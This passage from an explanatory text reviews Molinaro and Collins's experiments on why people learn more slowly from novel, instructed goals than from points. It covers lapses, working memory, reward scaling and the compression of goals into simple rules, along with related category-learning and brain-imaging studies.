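Molinaro and Collins begin the 2026 paper by stating that humans can "uniquely" assign value to new, abstract outcomes. In their 2023 paper, they write more cautiously that this flexibility "has so far only been shown in humans". The earlier wording fits the evidence better, because these experiments tested only people, and animals may not have shown the ability simply because nobody has tested them properly.

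Animals work for things other than food and water. Molinaro and Collins mention an early study in which monkeys spent long periods solving puzzles without any outside reward. This shows that monkeys can find a puzzle rewarding, but not that someone else can make an arbitrary picture valuable to them. Molinaro and Collins also describe a study in which researchers trained monkeys to judge either the colour or the movement of the same dots, depending on a cue. A cue can therefore change what a monkey treats as the right answer, but the experiment did not test whether monkeys could learn from a new picture that the cue had marked as the goal.

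The fractal task cannot show whether an animal is able to value a new picture, because it relies on written labels. An animal might fail only because it cannot read "Goal". A fairer test would first use food rewards and many pairs of pictures to teach the animal that a coloured frame marks the picture to aim for. The experimenters would then frame one of two new pictures, remove the frame, and use the pictures as the only feedback while the animal learned which lever to press.

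Success would show that an animal can learn from an outcome that has never come with food. The frame could have taken its value from food during training, but the same objection would apply to people, who learned what "Goal" means through past experience. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the animal might have forgotten which picture had the frame or lost interest once the food stopped.

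## Why people learn more slowly from new goals

When the goal picture changed on every trial, participants made about 1.7 more mistakes per image than with points. Molinaro and Collins considered three explanations. Participants might sometimes lose track of which picture is the goal, and so learn nothing, or the wrong thing, from the feedback. Holding a new goal in mind might take up working memory that they need for remembering the keys. Or they might recognise the goal but find it less rewarding than a point.

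### An experiment with one fixed goal

To help separate these explanations, Molinaro and Collins repeated the experiment but kept each participant's goal and nongoal fractals the same throughout. They chose pairs that were easy to tell apart and assigned them at random. Participants saw their pair during the instructions and again, with its labels, at the start of every Goals trial. Of the 121 students who finished, 93 passed the attention checks. The table compares their results, as Molinaro and Collins later reanalysed them, with those of the 90 people whose pictures kept changing. The ratings of felt reward come from the 2023 paper.

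| | Changing pictures: points | Changing pictures: fractals | Fixed pictures: points | Fixed pictures: fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct keys, all trials | 80% | 67% | 80% | 77% |
| Correct keys, last block of each type | 81% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Correct keys, last two appearances of each image | 93% | 82% | 93% | 92% |
| Recognising good outcomes (d-prime) | 3.99 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 3.93 |
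| Felt reward, from 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 3.49 | 3.60 | 3.41 |

With a fixed goal, the gap between fractals and points shrank from 13 percentage points to 3, or from about 1.7 extra mistakes per image to 0.4. The two results come from separate groups of students, but both groups did equally well with points, so the gap probably didn't shrink because the fixed-goal group was better at the task.

The remaining gap was statistically reliable over the whole experiment, but not in the last block. The data from that block were about five times as likely if fractals and points were equally effective as if they differed. People with a fixed goal also did better early on, choosing the right key 71% of the time in their first Goals block, compared with 57% for people whose goal kept changing.

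### Losing track of the goal

McDougle and colleagues suggested in their brain imaging study that occasional lapses might explain the slower learning. If lapses were the main cause, people should recognise goals less well wherever they learn less well from them. When the pictures changed, people were slightly worse at recognising fractals than points, as expected. But when the goal picture was fixed, they recognised it about as well as "+1" and still learned slightly less from it.

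If trouble recognising goals explained the learning gap, the people who had the most trouble should also have had the largest gap. With changing pictures, the correlation between the two was 0.03 in the 2023 analysis and 0.18 in the later one, and with a fixed picture it was 0.17. None of these correlations was statistically significant. A weak link is possible, especially as the researchers had excluded the people who made the most collection errors, which makes any link harder to detect.

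Another problem with this explanation is that lapses seem too rare to account for the whole gap. With changing pictures, people made collection errors on about 3 more trials in 100 for fractals than for points. Each image appeared about 13 times, so that is about 0.4 extra errors per image. A participant who has forgotten the goal will still guess right about half the time, so the number of lapses would be about double that, or 0.8 per image, against 1.7 extra mistakes. If a lapse only wastes a trial, it causes at most one mistake, so lapses would explain less than half of the gap. They could explain more only if people often drew the wrong conclusion from the feedback and then pressed wrong keys several times.

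Molinaro and Collins also used a learning model to test lapses. They compared the usual version, which sets $r$ to 1 whenever the goal picture appears, with one that sets $r$ to 1 whenever the participant presses the collection key, rightly or wrongly. If people learn from what they think they saw, the second version should predict their choices better. It did much worse in both experiments, which suggests that many collection errors were slips or late presses by people who had understood the feedback.

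Lapses do seem to matter when they happen. In a later experiment that used coloured shapes as goals, Molinaro and Collins found that people who failed to collect a goal were much less likely to choose correctly the next time they saw the same image. But some goals were still harder to learn from than others after the analysis accounted for these errors. Pan and colleagues found that participants learned better with two images than with six, even though they recognised the goal slightly less well with two, perhaps because they stopped paying attention to the feedback once they knew the answers.

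One result from the fixed-picture experiment gives more support to lapses as an explanation. In an analysis of individual trials, participants made more collection errors in Goals blocks than in Points blocks, and the difference shrank from block to block. Molinaro and Collins took this as a sign that the goal picture was becoming more attractive. But the collection key measures recognition of the picture at least as directly as attraction to it, so early lapses may have contributed to the early gap in learning.

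### Less room in working memory

If holding a new goal in mind uses working memory, a goal that never changes should use less, and the gap should shrink. In the fixed-picture experiment, about three quarters of the gap disappeared. But over more than 200 Goals trials, participants could also have become quicker at spotting their fractal or grown to like it, so the smaller gap does not by itself show that memory was responsible. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge these other explanations.

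They therefore measured working memory separately, with an *N-back task*. Participants watched a series of letters and pressed a key whenever the current letter matched the one $N$ letters earlier, where $N$ was 1, 2 or 3. For example, if $N$ is 2 and the letters are T, K, T, participants should press the key at the second T. The task is demanding because the letters to remember keep changing.

People who did better on the N-back task also learned faster. In the changing-picture experiment, the best model had two learning rates for each person, one for points and one for fractals. The rate for points was higher by 0.09 on average. N-back scores correlated with both rates, at 0.47 for points and 0.39 for fractals. In the fixed-picture experiment, the best model had only one learning rate for each person, and its correlation with N-back scores was 0.35.

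These correlations suggest that working memory helps people learn, whatever the feedback. They may also partly reflect effort, since students who take an online experiment seriously will tend to do well at both tasks. But they don't explain why people learn more slowly from fractals than from points. The difference between a person's two learning rates is more relevant to that question, and its correlation with N-back scores was only 0.08, which was not significant. If new goals slowed learning by taking up memory, one might expect the difference to be larger for people with low scores. Molinaro and Collins concluded that something besides working memory must contribute to the difference.

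That may well be right, but this result is weak evidence for it. Suppose that holding the goal in mind uses as much memory as one key association. Someone who could remember five associations now remembers four, and someone who could remember three now remembers two. The loss would be the same however much memory they started with. A difference between two estimated learning rates also contains the errors of both estimates, which makes a real correlation harder to find.

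Experiments that add to people's mental load while they learn are a more direct test. Ham, McDougle and Collins (2025), in *Dual Effects of Dual-Tasking on Instrumental Learning*, gave people a second task to do at the same time. Across three experiments, the second task could disrupt people's gradual learning from outcomes, even after the analysis separated this learning from working memory. Another version, *Dual Effects of Dual-Tasking on Learning*, describes the two processes as running in parallel and competing to control what people do. Holding a goal in mind might therefore slow learning in two ways, by crowding out the memory that K was right for the carrot and by interfering with the slower updating of estimates. However, remembering one fractal for a few seconds may not be demanding enough to have the same effect as a second task.

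### A weaker reward

Someone can recognise the goal, have plenty of memory to spare, and still not care much about a swirl of purple and green. Molinaro and Collins represented this possibility with a number, $\rho$, that scales the reward from goal pictures:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for "+1"} \\ \rho & \text{for the goal picture} \\ 0 & \text{for the other outcomes} \end{cases}$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, success in a Goals block raises the estimate for the right key less than success with points does. All estimates in this model started at 0. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a $\beta$ of 5, chosen only for illustration, one success with points raises the estimate to 0.3 and the chance of pressing the same key next time to about 69%. If $\rho$ is 0.71, one success in a Goals block raises the estimate only to 0.213 and the chance to about 59%. After many successes, the chances approach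 99% and 95%, so the gap narrows but does not close.

The average $\rho$ was 0.71 in the changing-picture experiment and 0.94 in the fixed-picture one. Goal pictures therefore appeared to be worth about 30% less than points when they kept changing and only 6% less when they stayed the same. In both experiments, people with a lower $\rho$ tended to have a larger gap in learning, with correlations of −0.69 and −0.64.

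These results are less persuasive than they look. With changing pictures, the range of plausible averages for $\rho$ was 0.50 to 0.93, which is clearly below 1, but the model with two learning rates predicted choices somewhat better than the model with $\rho$. With a fixed picture, the model with $\rho$ was the best, but the range was 0.69 to 1.21, which includes 1, so goal pictures may have been worth as much as points. The correlations between $\rho$ and the learning gap are also unsurprising, because the researchers estimated $\rho$ from the same choices they used to measure the gap, and the model includes $\rho$ only to account for differences between fractals and points.

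Fitting the model to people's choices also cannot distinguish someone who finds the goal picture less rewarding from someone who values it fully but follows their estimates less consistently. Every estimate starts at 0, so multiplying the reward by 0.71 multiplies every later estimate by 0.71 as well. Softmax then multiplies the estimates by $\beta$, so a $\beta$ that is 29% lower in Goals blocks would produce the same choices as the smaller reward.

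Participants rated goal pictures as slightly less rewarding than points in both experiments, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference was nearly the same with changing pictures (0.20) as with a fixed one (0.19), although the learning gap was more than four times as large with changing pictures. By the end, when they gave their ratings, participants with a fixed picture were also learning about as well from it as from points. People may therefore find goal pictures less rewarding without this feeling having much effect on how fast they learn.

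In the fixed-picture experiment, participants also rated how much they liked each fractal, again from 1 to 5. Before the instructions, they liked the future goal picture only 0.05 points more than the other one, which is no real preference. By the end, they liked it 0.65 points more. The goal picture seems to have gained some value of its own, much as the light did for the rat.

The growing preference for the goal picture could have more ordinary causes. Both pictures appeared at the start of every Goals trial, but participants chose correctly 77% of the time, so they saw the goal picture as feedback more than three times as often as the other. People often come to like things they see frequently. Participants may also have felt that they were supposed to like a picture labelled "Goal". Even if the growing preference did reflect reward, it would still have to explain why a fixed goal gave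 a large advantage in the first block.

Molinaro and Collins speculate that a weaker reward could be useful because it would stop people from becoming too attached to arbitrary goals that someone else has set, though neither experiment tested this.

### How the interpretation changed

In 2023, Molinaro and Collins found some evidence for all three explanations, although they considered the role of lapses marginal. By 2026, they considered lapses ruled out, because people recognised goals so well but still learned less from them. They now think working memory is the main explanation. In this account, people with a fixed goal improve because they no longer have to hold it in working memory and can rely on longer-term memory.

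They also reinterpreted the liking ratings, which showed a growing preference for the goal picture. In 2023 they used this preference as part of the evidence for a difference in reward, and in 2026 they used it to support the move to longer-term memory. The ratings fit either account, since people could come to like a picture more because they have practised recognising it as a success.

The two experiments discussed here could not settle why people did better with a fixed goal, and Molinaro and Collins call that evidence inconclusive. The stronger evidence for memory comes from later experiments that varied how many goals people had and how easily a simple rule could describe them. The weaker-reward explanation mostly dropped out of the discussion, though no new test ruled it out. It is still possible that, with new goals, people both have less memory to spare and care a little less about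 the result.

### Pictures are harder to read than points

Points are also more familiar than fractals and quicker to take in, and numbers may be especially easy to interpret as good or bad. Any of these differences could slow learning even if holding a goal in mind took no mental effort.

The fractals in the fixed-picture experiment were just as intricate as the changing ones, but the gap was only 3 percentage points, so detail alone is unlikely to explain all of the larger gap. Still, a fractal is much easier to recognise on its two-hundredth appearance than on its first, and a participant with a fixed goal could just look for its main colour. When the picture changes on every trial, people have to take in an unfamiliar, detailed image each time, so the larger gap could come from the effort of seeing the image as well as remembering it.

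This visual difference was absent when Pan and colleagues made "+0" the goal, but people still learned less well from "+0" than from "+1". An unusual goal can therefore slow learning even when it is easy to read. In the researchers' model, the difference came from people relying less on working memory to choose keys, and there was no sign that they forgot the keys any faster. Their choices also didn't become more random, which Pan and colleagues would have expected if people had lost motivation.

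But people have long experience of "+0" as a sign of having won nothing, and must set that aside to treat it as a success. The slower learning may come from this conflict, in which case the result is weak evidence about how people learn from new fractals, which had no meaning to begin with.

Molinaro and Collins proposed replacing the points with green and red marks, which are more abstract than numbers but already associated with right and wrong. If people learned as well from the marks as from points, numbers would have no special advantage. If they learned less well, part of the gap between fractals and points would be due to the numbers.

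Molinaro and Collins suggest that this control might also show whether fractals are harder to process visually. It could do so only partly, because a green mark is both simpler and more familiar than a fractal. It would help to add plain but unfamiliar symbols, such as a hook labelled "Goal" next to a wedge labelled "Nongoal". If people learned as poorly when these symbols changed as they did with changing fractals, visual detail could not be the main problem. If they learned much better, the detail would matter, although perhaps only because a hook is easier to remember.

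## How a simple rule for the goal reduces the cost

If new goals slow learning because people have to hold them in working memory, people should learn faster once they no longer need to. This idea is central to how Molinaro and Collins now explain both why new goals slow learning and how that effect can shrink.

### From a remembered picture to a rule

Suppose the volunteer's goal is a fractal with a purple centre, green spirals and a jagged edge, while the nongoal fractal is mostly orange. At first she keeps as much of the goal picture in working memory as she can and compares the feedback with it. Later she notices that she only has to check for purple. Molinaro and Collins call this step *reward function compression*, which means replacing a detailed picture, or a list of pictures, with a simpler rule that picks out the same outcomes.

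If the rule stays the same from trial to trial, it can move into long-term memory. She then recognises a success as soon as she sees it, much as she does with "+1", and has more working memory left to remember that K goes with the carrot.

With four goal pictures, the reward function starts out as a list:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o \in \{g_1, g_2, g_3, g_4\} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

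If all four goals are purple and none of the other pictures are, the compressed version is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o \text{ is purple} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both functions give every outcome the same reward, so the delta rule would learn equally well from either. They differ only in how much a person has to store and check. An artificial agent that received $r$ as a finished number would learn the same way whichever function its engineer wrote.

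### From one goal to four

The fixed-picture experiment fits this account but also fits several others. Molinaro and Collins therefore varied the number of goals within one experiment. The 54 people in their analysis completed Goals blocks with one, two, three or four pairs of goal and nongoal fractals. They chose keys less accurately in blocks with more pairs.

With one pair, they chose correctly about as often as people in the first Goals block of the fixed-picture experiment (71%). Their accuracy with four pairs was close to that of people in the first Goals block of the changing-picture experiment (57%). Learning from four recurring goals was therefore about as hard as learning from a new goal on every trial. This may be because four goals are already more than people can remember alongside six key associations, so adding more would make little difference.

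The effect of the number of pairs is harder to explain. Each trial began with a labelled preview of the pair in use, so participants never needed to remember more than one goal picture at a time. Someone who read each preview and forgot it after the feedback would learn equally well from one pair or four. The drop in accuracy with more pairs therefore implies that people carry something over from one trial to the next. They may try to keep all the goals in mind, which gets harder as the number of goals grows. Or, when there is only one pair, they may soon know the goal so well that they can ignore the preview. Both explanations fit Molinaro and Collins's account, and this experiment cannot distinguish between them.

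Familiarity is another explanation. In a block of 72 trials, a single pair would appear in all 72 previews, but each of four pairs would appear in only 18. People with four goals get less practice at recognising each one and have a larger number of similar-looking fractals to tell apart.

### The same goals with an easy or a hard rule

Molinaro and Collins ran an experiment with coloured shapes to separate the number of goals from the difficulty of describing them, and analysed data from 51 people. Every Goals block had the same number of goals. People could identify the goals by a single feature in "compressible" blocks, but needed all three features in "incompressible" blocks.

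Eight figures are enough to show the contrast. Each is full or empty, orange or green, and a cross or a circle.

| Figure | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full orange cross | Goal | Goal |
| Full orange circle | Goal | Nongoal |
| Full green cross | Goal | Nongoal |
| Full green circle | Goal | Goal |
| Empty orange cross | Nongoal | Nongoal |
| Empty orange circle | Nongoal | Goal |
| Empty green cross | Nongoal | Goal |
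| Empty green circle | Nongoal | Nongoal |

Both columns have four goals. Under the easy rule, the volunteer only has to check whether the figure is full. Under the hard rule, knowing that it is full doesn't help, because only two of the four full figures are goals. Knowing that it is full and orange doesn't help either, because the full orange cross is a goal and the full orange circle is not.

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, gives an exact measure of this difference. He writes a category as a logical formula using only "and", "or" and "not", and counts the feature mentions in the shortest version. Listing four figures with three features each takes 12 mentions. The easy list starts as "full orange cross, or full orange circle, or full green cross, or full green circle". The first two figures differ only in shape, so they merge into "full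 orange". The last two merge into "full green", and these merge into "full", which is one mention.

No such merging is possible under the hard rule, because any two of its goals differ in two features. The most one can do is group the terms:

$$\text{full and (orange cross or green circle), or empty and (green cross or orange circle)}$$

This still takes 10 mentions, so the formula is hardly shorter than the list.

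The two rules come from a set of six that the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published in 1961. They worked out every distinct way of dividing eight such figures into two groups of four and tested how easily people learned each one. *Comparing methods of category learning* (Morgan and Johansen, 2020) describes the six types and the many later attempts to reproduce the results. In the original study, Type I, a rule about one feature, was the easiest. Type II, which depends on a combination of two features, such as "full orange or empty green", came second. Types III, IV and V followed. In these, one feature sorts six of the eight figures correctly and the other two are exceptions. Type VI, the hard rule in the table, came last. The order of the middle types changes with the instructions and the figures, but Type I is fairly reliably the easiest and Type VI the hardest.

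Feldman found that the shortest formulas for the six types contain 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 mentions of features, which matches the original order of difficulty. He then tested 41 kinds of category with three or four features, and people learned those with longer formulas less well. Formula length and whether the category contained the smaller or larger group of figures together explained about half of the variation in performance.

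The length of a rule also depends on the notation. Morgan and Johansen describe a fairly short way to state the hard rule. The volunteer remembers one goal, such as the full orange cross, and counts how many features of a new figure differ from it. The figure is a goal if zero or two features differ, but not if one or three do. She could easily store this "odd-even" rule, but applying it would take a lot of work, because she would have to check all three features and count the differences every time feedback appeared.

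Molinaro and Collins found that people learned better when the goals followed a simple rule. Participants chose the right key 71% of the time in the second compressible block, compared with 61% in the last incompressible block. If each image appears 12 times, that is about 3.5 mistakes per image instead of 4.7. Accuracy was also 71% in the first Goals block with one fixed fractal, and close to 61% with four pairs of fractals. Several goals that share a simple rule may be about as easy to handle as a single goal. This comparison is rough because coloured shapes are simpler than fractals and the blocks came at different points in the experiments.

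(The example of a hard rule that Molinaro and Collins print is actually of Type V, in which one feature sorts six of the eight figures correctly. If participants saw sets like that one, the hard condition was easier than intended, and a true Type VI rule might have produced a larger difference.)

This experiment is the strongest of the four, because neither the number of goals nor the familiarity of the figures can explain the difference. But it does not show that participants formed a rule they could put into words. Under the easy rule, every full figure is labeled "Goal" and no empty figure is, so fullness could gain value by association, as the light did for the rat. Under the hard rule, each feature goes with "Goal" exactly half the time, so no feature would gain more value than its opposite. A learner who kept a running value for each feature would therefore benefit from the easy rule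 without consciously forming it.

Morgan and Johansen's results make it somewhat more plausible that people use verbal rules, since participants' reported rules largely matched their performance. The results also suggest caution about generalizing from the classic coloured shapes. Participants sorted drawings of rocket ships that differed in wing width, stripe length and booster size. After 320 training trials, those learning the Type VI rule were still not reliably better than chance, and did much worse than people in a well-known earlier study that used figures like Shepard and colleagues'. Morgan and Johansen conclude that the classic shapes make compact verbal rules unusually easy to form. People may find it harder to compress goals whose important features have no name as convenient as "the full ones".

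### Does repetition help on its own?

People also get repeated practice with the same feature when the goal follows a simple rule, and with the same picture when the goal is fixed. Each success may simply make a goal picture a little more valuable. Molinaro and Collins tested this by changing how often a picture returned while keeping the rest of the task the same.

Each Goals block had six images, divided into three groups of two. For one group, the same pair of fractals served as goal and nongoal on 75% of trials, for another on 50%, and for the last on 25%. On the other trials, participants saw a completely new pair. If each image appeared 12 times, the most repeated pair would come up 18 times in a block and the least repeated pair 6 times. The repeated pairs returned in later blocks, which gave any benefit more time to build up.

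The design also had to stop the preview from revealing the correct key. If a certain fractal always came before the carrot, participants could get ready to press K as soon as they saw that fractal. Molinaro and Collins therefore used each repeated pair for two images that had different correct keys.

The 51 people in the analysis were right 66% of the time with the most repeated pictures, 61% with the middle group and 64% with the least repeated. If repetition helped, accuracy should have risen steadily with it. The difference between 66% and 61% was statistically significant, but the more relevant difference, between 66% and 64%, was not. The data for that comparison were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Participants also recognised the goals about equally well in all three groups.

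Participants averaged 64% over all the Goals trials and 81% with points, so they had plenty of room to improve. Seeing the same picture on three quarters of trials helped them no more than changing pictures had helped the earlier group, who averaged 67%.

These results are evidence against the idea that a goal picture gains value each time it appears, regardless of context. They don't show that repetition is useless, because participants saw the repeated pictures among so many new ones. With 12 appearances per image, half of the 72 trials would have used a new pair, for a total of 39 pairs in one block. Participants could not know in advance whether the next pair would be familiar, so they had to read every preview. Someone might therefore recognise an old goal picture and still gain nothing from it. Molinaro and Collins similarly argue that people had no chance to compress such a large set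 of goals, so working memory stayed busy throughout.

A fairer test of repetition might use only four fractals, with no common feature, and continue for several hundred trials. If people eventually did as well as they do with a single fractal, repetition alone would be enough, and a rule would only speed up the improvement.

### Swapping the labels

The preview shows which picture is the goal on every trial, so perhaps people follow the latest label and ignore earlier ones. If so, swapping the labels should do no harm. Swapping them also tests whether an instructed goal, unlike a secondary reward, loses its value as soon as the label moves to another picture.

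Molinaro and Collins again used six images in pairs and analyzed data from 51 people. Each image appeared 12 times in a block.

| Group | Goal pictures for each image | Correct keys | Recognising goals (d-prime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, consistent labels | One picture, the goal 12 times | 62% | 3.60 |
| Two pairs, consistent labels | Two pictures, each the goal 6 times | 61% | 3.48 |
| One pair, swapped labels | Two pictures, each the goal 6 times and the nongoal 6 times | 55% | 2.89 |

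The group with two consistent pairs is a control for the group with swapped labels. Both groups have the same number of goal pictures, and each picture is the goal equally often in both groups. The only important difference is that a goal picture in the control group is never a nongoal. Participants did reliably worse with swapped labels than with one or two consistent pairs. Using one consistent pair instead of two doubled the repetitions but made almost no difference, in line with the repetition experiment.

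Earlier labels therefore interfere with people's memory of later ones. A participant sees in the preview that the blue fractal is now the goal, but when it appears as feedback a few seconds later, she may remember it as the one to avoid because it had that label earlier.

Molinaro and Collins think that such recognition errors do not fully explain the drop in learning. People who had more trouble recognising the goals with swapped labels did not reliably show a larger drop (the correlation was 0.23 and not significant). But recognition errors are a more plausible explanation here than in the changing-picture experiment. If misses and false alarms are equally common, a d-prime of 3.60 corresponds to about 3.6 errors per 100 outcomes and a d-prime of 2.89 to about 7.4. Over 12 appearances, the difference adds roughly half an error per image. The learning gap of 7 percentage points is not much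 larger, at 0.84 extra mistakes per image. Someone who mixes up the two pictures also learns something false, because she takes a failure for a success and may then repeat the wrong key.

Whichever explanation is right, old labels must have some influence on how people read a goal, because people were worse at recognising pictures whose labels had changed.

People did poorly even with consistent labels, which is harder to explain. In this experiment, accuracy was 62% for pictures that were always goals, compared with 77% in the experiment where everyone had one fixed goal throughout. The participants were different, but the gap is large, which suggests that the cost of a goal depends on what other goals a person has at the time. Each block had five different goal pictures, and two of those were sometimes nongoals, so no simple rule could cover them all. Participants may have had to check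 every preview because they could not easily tell which pictures had consistent labels.

### Practice and automatic recognition

The last step in the account, from working memory to long-term memory, comes from older research on how skills become automatic. In experiments published in 1977, Shiffrin and Schneider had people search displays for target letters or digits. With practice, people found the targets quickly and with little effort, provided that a target on one trial was never a distractor on another. When the same characters kept switching roles, the search stayed slow and effortful. Swapped labels also break this condition, because the earlier goal becomes the nongoal several times within a block.

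Logan's 1988 theory of automatisation fits less well. Logan proposed that people store a separate memory of every encounter with a problem. At first they work out the answer, but as the memories accumulate, one of them comes to mind before they have finished working it out. On this theory, practice makes people faster without giving them a simpler rule, so someone could come to recognise four unrelated fractals automatically just by seeing each often enough as a goal.

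Molinaro and Collins draw on both lines of research for the idea that consistent practice makes a process automatic, but they argue that a set of goals must be stable and also simple enough to fit into working memory before it can become automatic. Their repetition experiment gives this some support, because seeing a picture more often did not help. However, automatic skills can take hundreds or thousands of trials to develop, and a participant would have seen the repeated pictures far less often than that. The experiment therefore shows that a simple rule helps early on, when memories of individual pictures are still few, but not that a rule is necessary in the long run.

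There is also no direct evidence yet that participants moved their rules into long-term memory. Accuracy improves when goals are simple, as the account predicts, but it would also improve if people kept the rule only in working memory, because "full" takes up less room than four figures in either kind of memory. Researchers could test this by removing the preview without warning late in a block. They could also bring people back the next day and show them the figures again without labels. If people could still pick out the goals immediately, the rule must have outlasted working memory.

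### Compression in the brain

Brain imaging suggests that people represent the same images more simply when they need fewer features to sort them. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex compression during concept learning*, Mack, Preston and Love (2020) scanned 23 people while they sorted eight drawings of insects that differed in their legs, antennae and mouthparts. Participants sorted the insects by one feature, by a combination of two, and by all three. The three-feature problem had the same structure as the hard rule in the table above.

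Mack and colleagues measured how many independent patterns they needed to account for 90% of the variation in brain activity across a set of trials. If there are $n$ trials and $k$ patterns are enough, the compression score is

$$1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

With 40 trials, for example, 10 patterns would give a score of 0.75 and 20 would give 0.5. A higher score means the brain activity varies in fewer ways.

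In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, compression increased as people learned, and it increased more for problems with simpler rules. No other region showed this combination. Frömer and colleagues found that activity in this region, among others, tracked how well a chosen product fitted the instruction, so it is a plausible place to look for a compressed reward function. People with more compression there also tended to focus on fewer features, as estimated from their choices. But Mack and colleagues could not tell whether the region simplifies the information itself or reflects simplification done elsewhere.

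In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) studied how people discover which features matter. Their 33 participants learned which of two fruits each Pac-Man-like character preferred. The characters differed in colour, stripe direction and mouth direction, and participants had to work out which two of these features were relevant in each block. Ignoring the irrelevant feature would reduce the kinds of character to learn about from eight to four.

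Cortese and colleagues compared people's choices with both kinds of learner. Most people's choices matched the eight-character learner more closely in the first block, but the simpler, four-character learner more closely by the last. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active in blocks where people seemed to use the simpler strategy. Part of this pattern may come from the models, because the simpler learner also learns faster, so if people learned faster for any other reason, their choices would still tend to fit that learner better.

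A second experiment, with 22 of the same people, avoids some of this difficulty. Participants tried to enlarge a disc and earned more money the larger it grew. They did not know that its size depended on how closely activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for one feature of the characters. They then returned to the fruit task. The simpler strategy explained their choices better in 123 of 176 blocks (70%) when the rewarded feature was relevant to the rule, but in only 90 of 176 (51%) when it was not. Associating a feature with reward seems to make people more likely to build a rule around it.

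This is good evidence that value can affect which features people use, but Cortese and colleagues studied the equivalent of how people simplify the vegetables in the carrot experiment, not how they simplify the goal pictures. Their participants saw a green box around a correct choice and a red one around a mistake, so they never had to work out whether they had succeeded. Mack and colleagues' participants also received direct feedback on whether they were right. A closer test would scan people during the experiment with easy and hard goal rules and measure compression when the feedback appears.

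### How people might find the rule

Molinaro and Collins don't specify how people get from examples of goals to a rule. They suggest drawing on research into function learning, which studies how people learn the relation between one quantity and another. They mention two possibilities, which could work together. People might test explicit rules, such as "the full ones are goals", or judge how similar a new outcome is to goals they remember. A third possibility is that people gradually learn which features to attend to. *Coordinating multiple mental faculties during learning* (2025) describes a computer model that learns this way, and its attention weights reproduced the pattern of compression that Mack and colleagues had found in the brain.

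New outcomes could help distinguish these mechanisms. Suppose the goals have been full crosses and circles in orange and green, and the volunteer now sees a full purple star. If she is using the rule "full", she should treat the star as a success without hesitation. If she is comparing it with remembered goals, she should be less sure, because it shares only one feature with them. Learned attention to fullness would lead to nearly the same response as the explicit rule. A sudden change of rule might separate those two, because someone testing explicit rules could switch at once, while learned attention would take time to shift.

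People might also settle for a rule that is only roughly right. With a Type V set, a one-feature rule would be wrong about two of the eight figures. If the figures came up equally often, the volunteer would save memory but learn the wrong thing from about a quarter of her feedback. Molinaro and Collins suggest that imperfect compression may lead to systematic errors like these, but they did not test this.

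### From instructed pictures to personal goals

All the participants came from UC Berkeley's research pool and took part online. Molinaro and Collins excluded 16 of the 67 people who completed the repetition experiment and 20 of the 71 who completed the one with swapped labels. As in the earlier experiments, this removed people who made many collection errors, so the results may understate the cost of goals for some people. They also provide little evidence on whether a simple rule would help those people.

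The goals were also brief, arbitrary and set by somebody else. A person who decides to get fit has to choose what counts as success, remember it for months and decide what to do when it conflicts with other aims. Molinaro and Collins hope that their findings will help people achieve such goals. For example, someone could replace "get fit" with "walk to work", which is easier to remember and check. But they have not tested whether people who simplify a personal resolution in this way are more likely to keep it. Working memory may not be the main obstacle, since people often remember what they resolved to do and still don't do it.

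A simple rule can also leave out part of what made the goal worthwhile. Molinaro and Collins compare compression with the process the philosopher Nguyen describes in *Value Capture* (2024). Someone with rich and subtle values enters a social setting that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and these versions come to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen gives the example of a couple on a long holiday in Europe who would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily targets.

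The comparison is suggestive, but the experiments are not evidence for it. In the laboratory, "full" picks out exactly the same goals as the complete list, so participants lose nothing by using it. A step count, however, is a poor substitute for a good holiday, and a device supplies it, whereas participants had to find their rule themselves. A closer experiment could offer people a simple rule that picks out most of the goals but misses some of the most valuable ones, and test whether they keep using it after they notice what it misses.

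## Which step of learning bears the cost

People learn better from goals that follow a simple rule, but accuracy alone does not show which step of learning becomes easier. When the carrot appears, the volunteer chooses a key. When the fractal appears, she has to recognise it as a success or a failure, then change her estimate for the key she pressed. A demanding goal could interfere with any of these steps, and each kind of interference would make her press more wrong keys.

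The collection key makes recognition the easiest step to check. In the experiment with one to four pairs of fractals, Molinaro and Collins found an average d-prime of 3.86 for fractals and 3.78 for points. As the number of pairs rose, people chose the correct key less often but d-prime did not fall, so recognition errors cannot explain the drop in correct choices.

The experiment with coloured shapes is less clear. D-prime was about 0.8 lower under the hard rule than under the easy one, a bigger difference than swapping the labels had made. But after allowing for earlier collection errors, the odds of a correct press were still about 1.7 times as high under the easy rule as under the hard one. Recognition errors probably account for some but not all of the difference between the rules.

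This analysis only covers outright errors. Someone may recognise every goal and still learn less from it, because recognising it took effort or because they were busy holding it in mind. Collection errors would not reveal this, so Molinaro and Collins fitted a learning model to people's choices to find which of its terms had to change when the goal became harder.

### The model, term by term

The core of the model is the table of estimates from the first section, which all start at 1/3. The delta rule updates them, but the model allows a smaller step after a failure:

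$$Q_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} Q + \alpha (1 - Q) & \text{after a success} \\ Q + \zeta \alpha (0 - Q) & \text{after a failure} \end{cases}$$

The multiplier $\zeta$ lies between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.25 and $\zeta = 1$, one failure cuts the chance of pressing the same key for that image from 33% to about 6%. With $\zeta = 0.5$ the chance falls to 15%, and with $\zeta = 0$ the learner ignores failures. The model cannot represent someone who learns more from failure than from success.

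On every trial, the estimates also drift back towards their starting value:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \phi \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - Q\right)$$

This is forgetting, at a rate of $\phi$ per trial. A block has six images, so a learner goes through six rounds of forgetting, on average, before she sees the carrot again.

The next term, *stickiness*, covers a tendency to repeat or avoid the key one has just pressed, whatever the image and whatever the result. The model adds a number $\eta$ to the estimate for that key on the following trial:

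$$W(\text{key}) = \begin{cases} Q(\text{key}) + \eta & \text{if it was the last key pressed} \\ Q(\text{key}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

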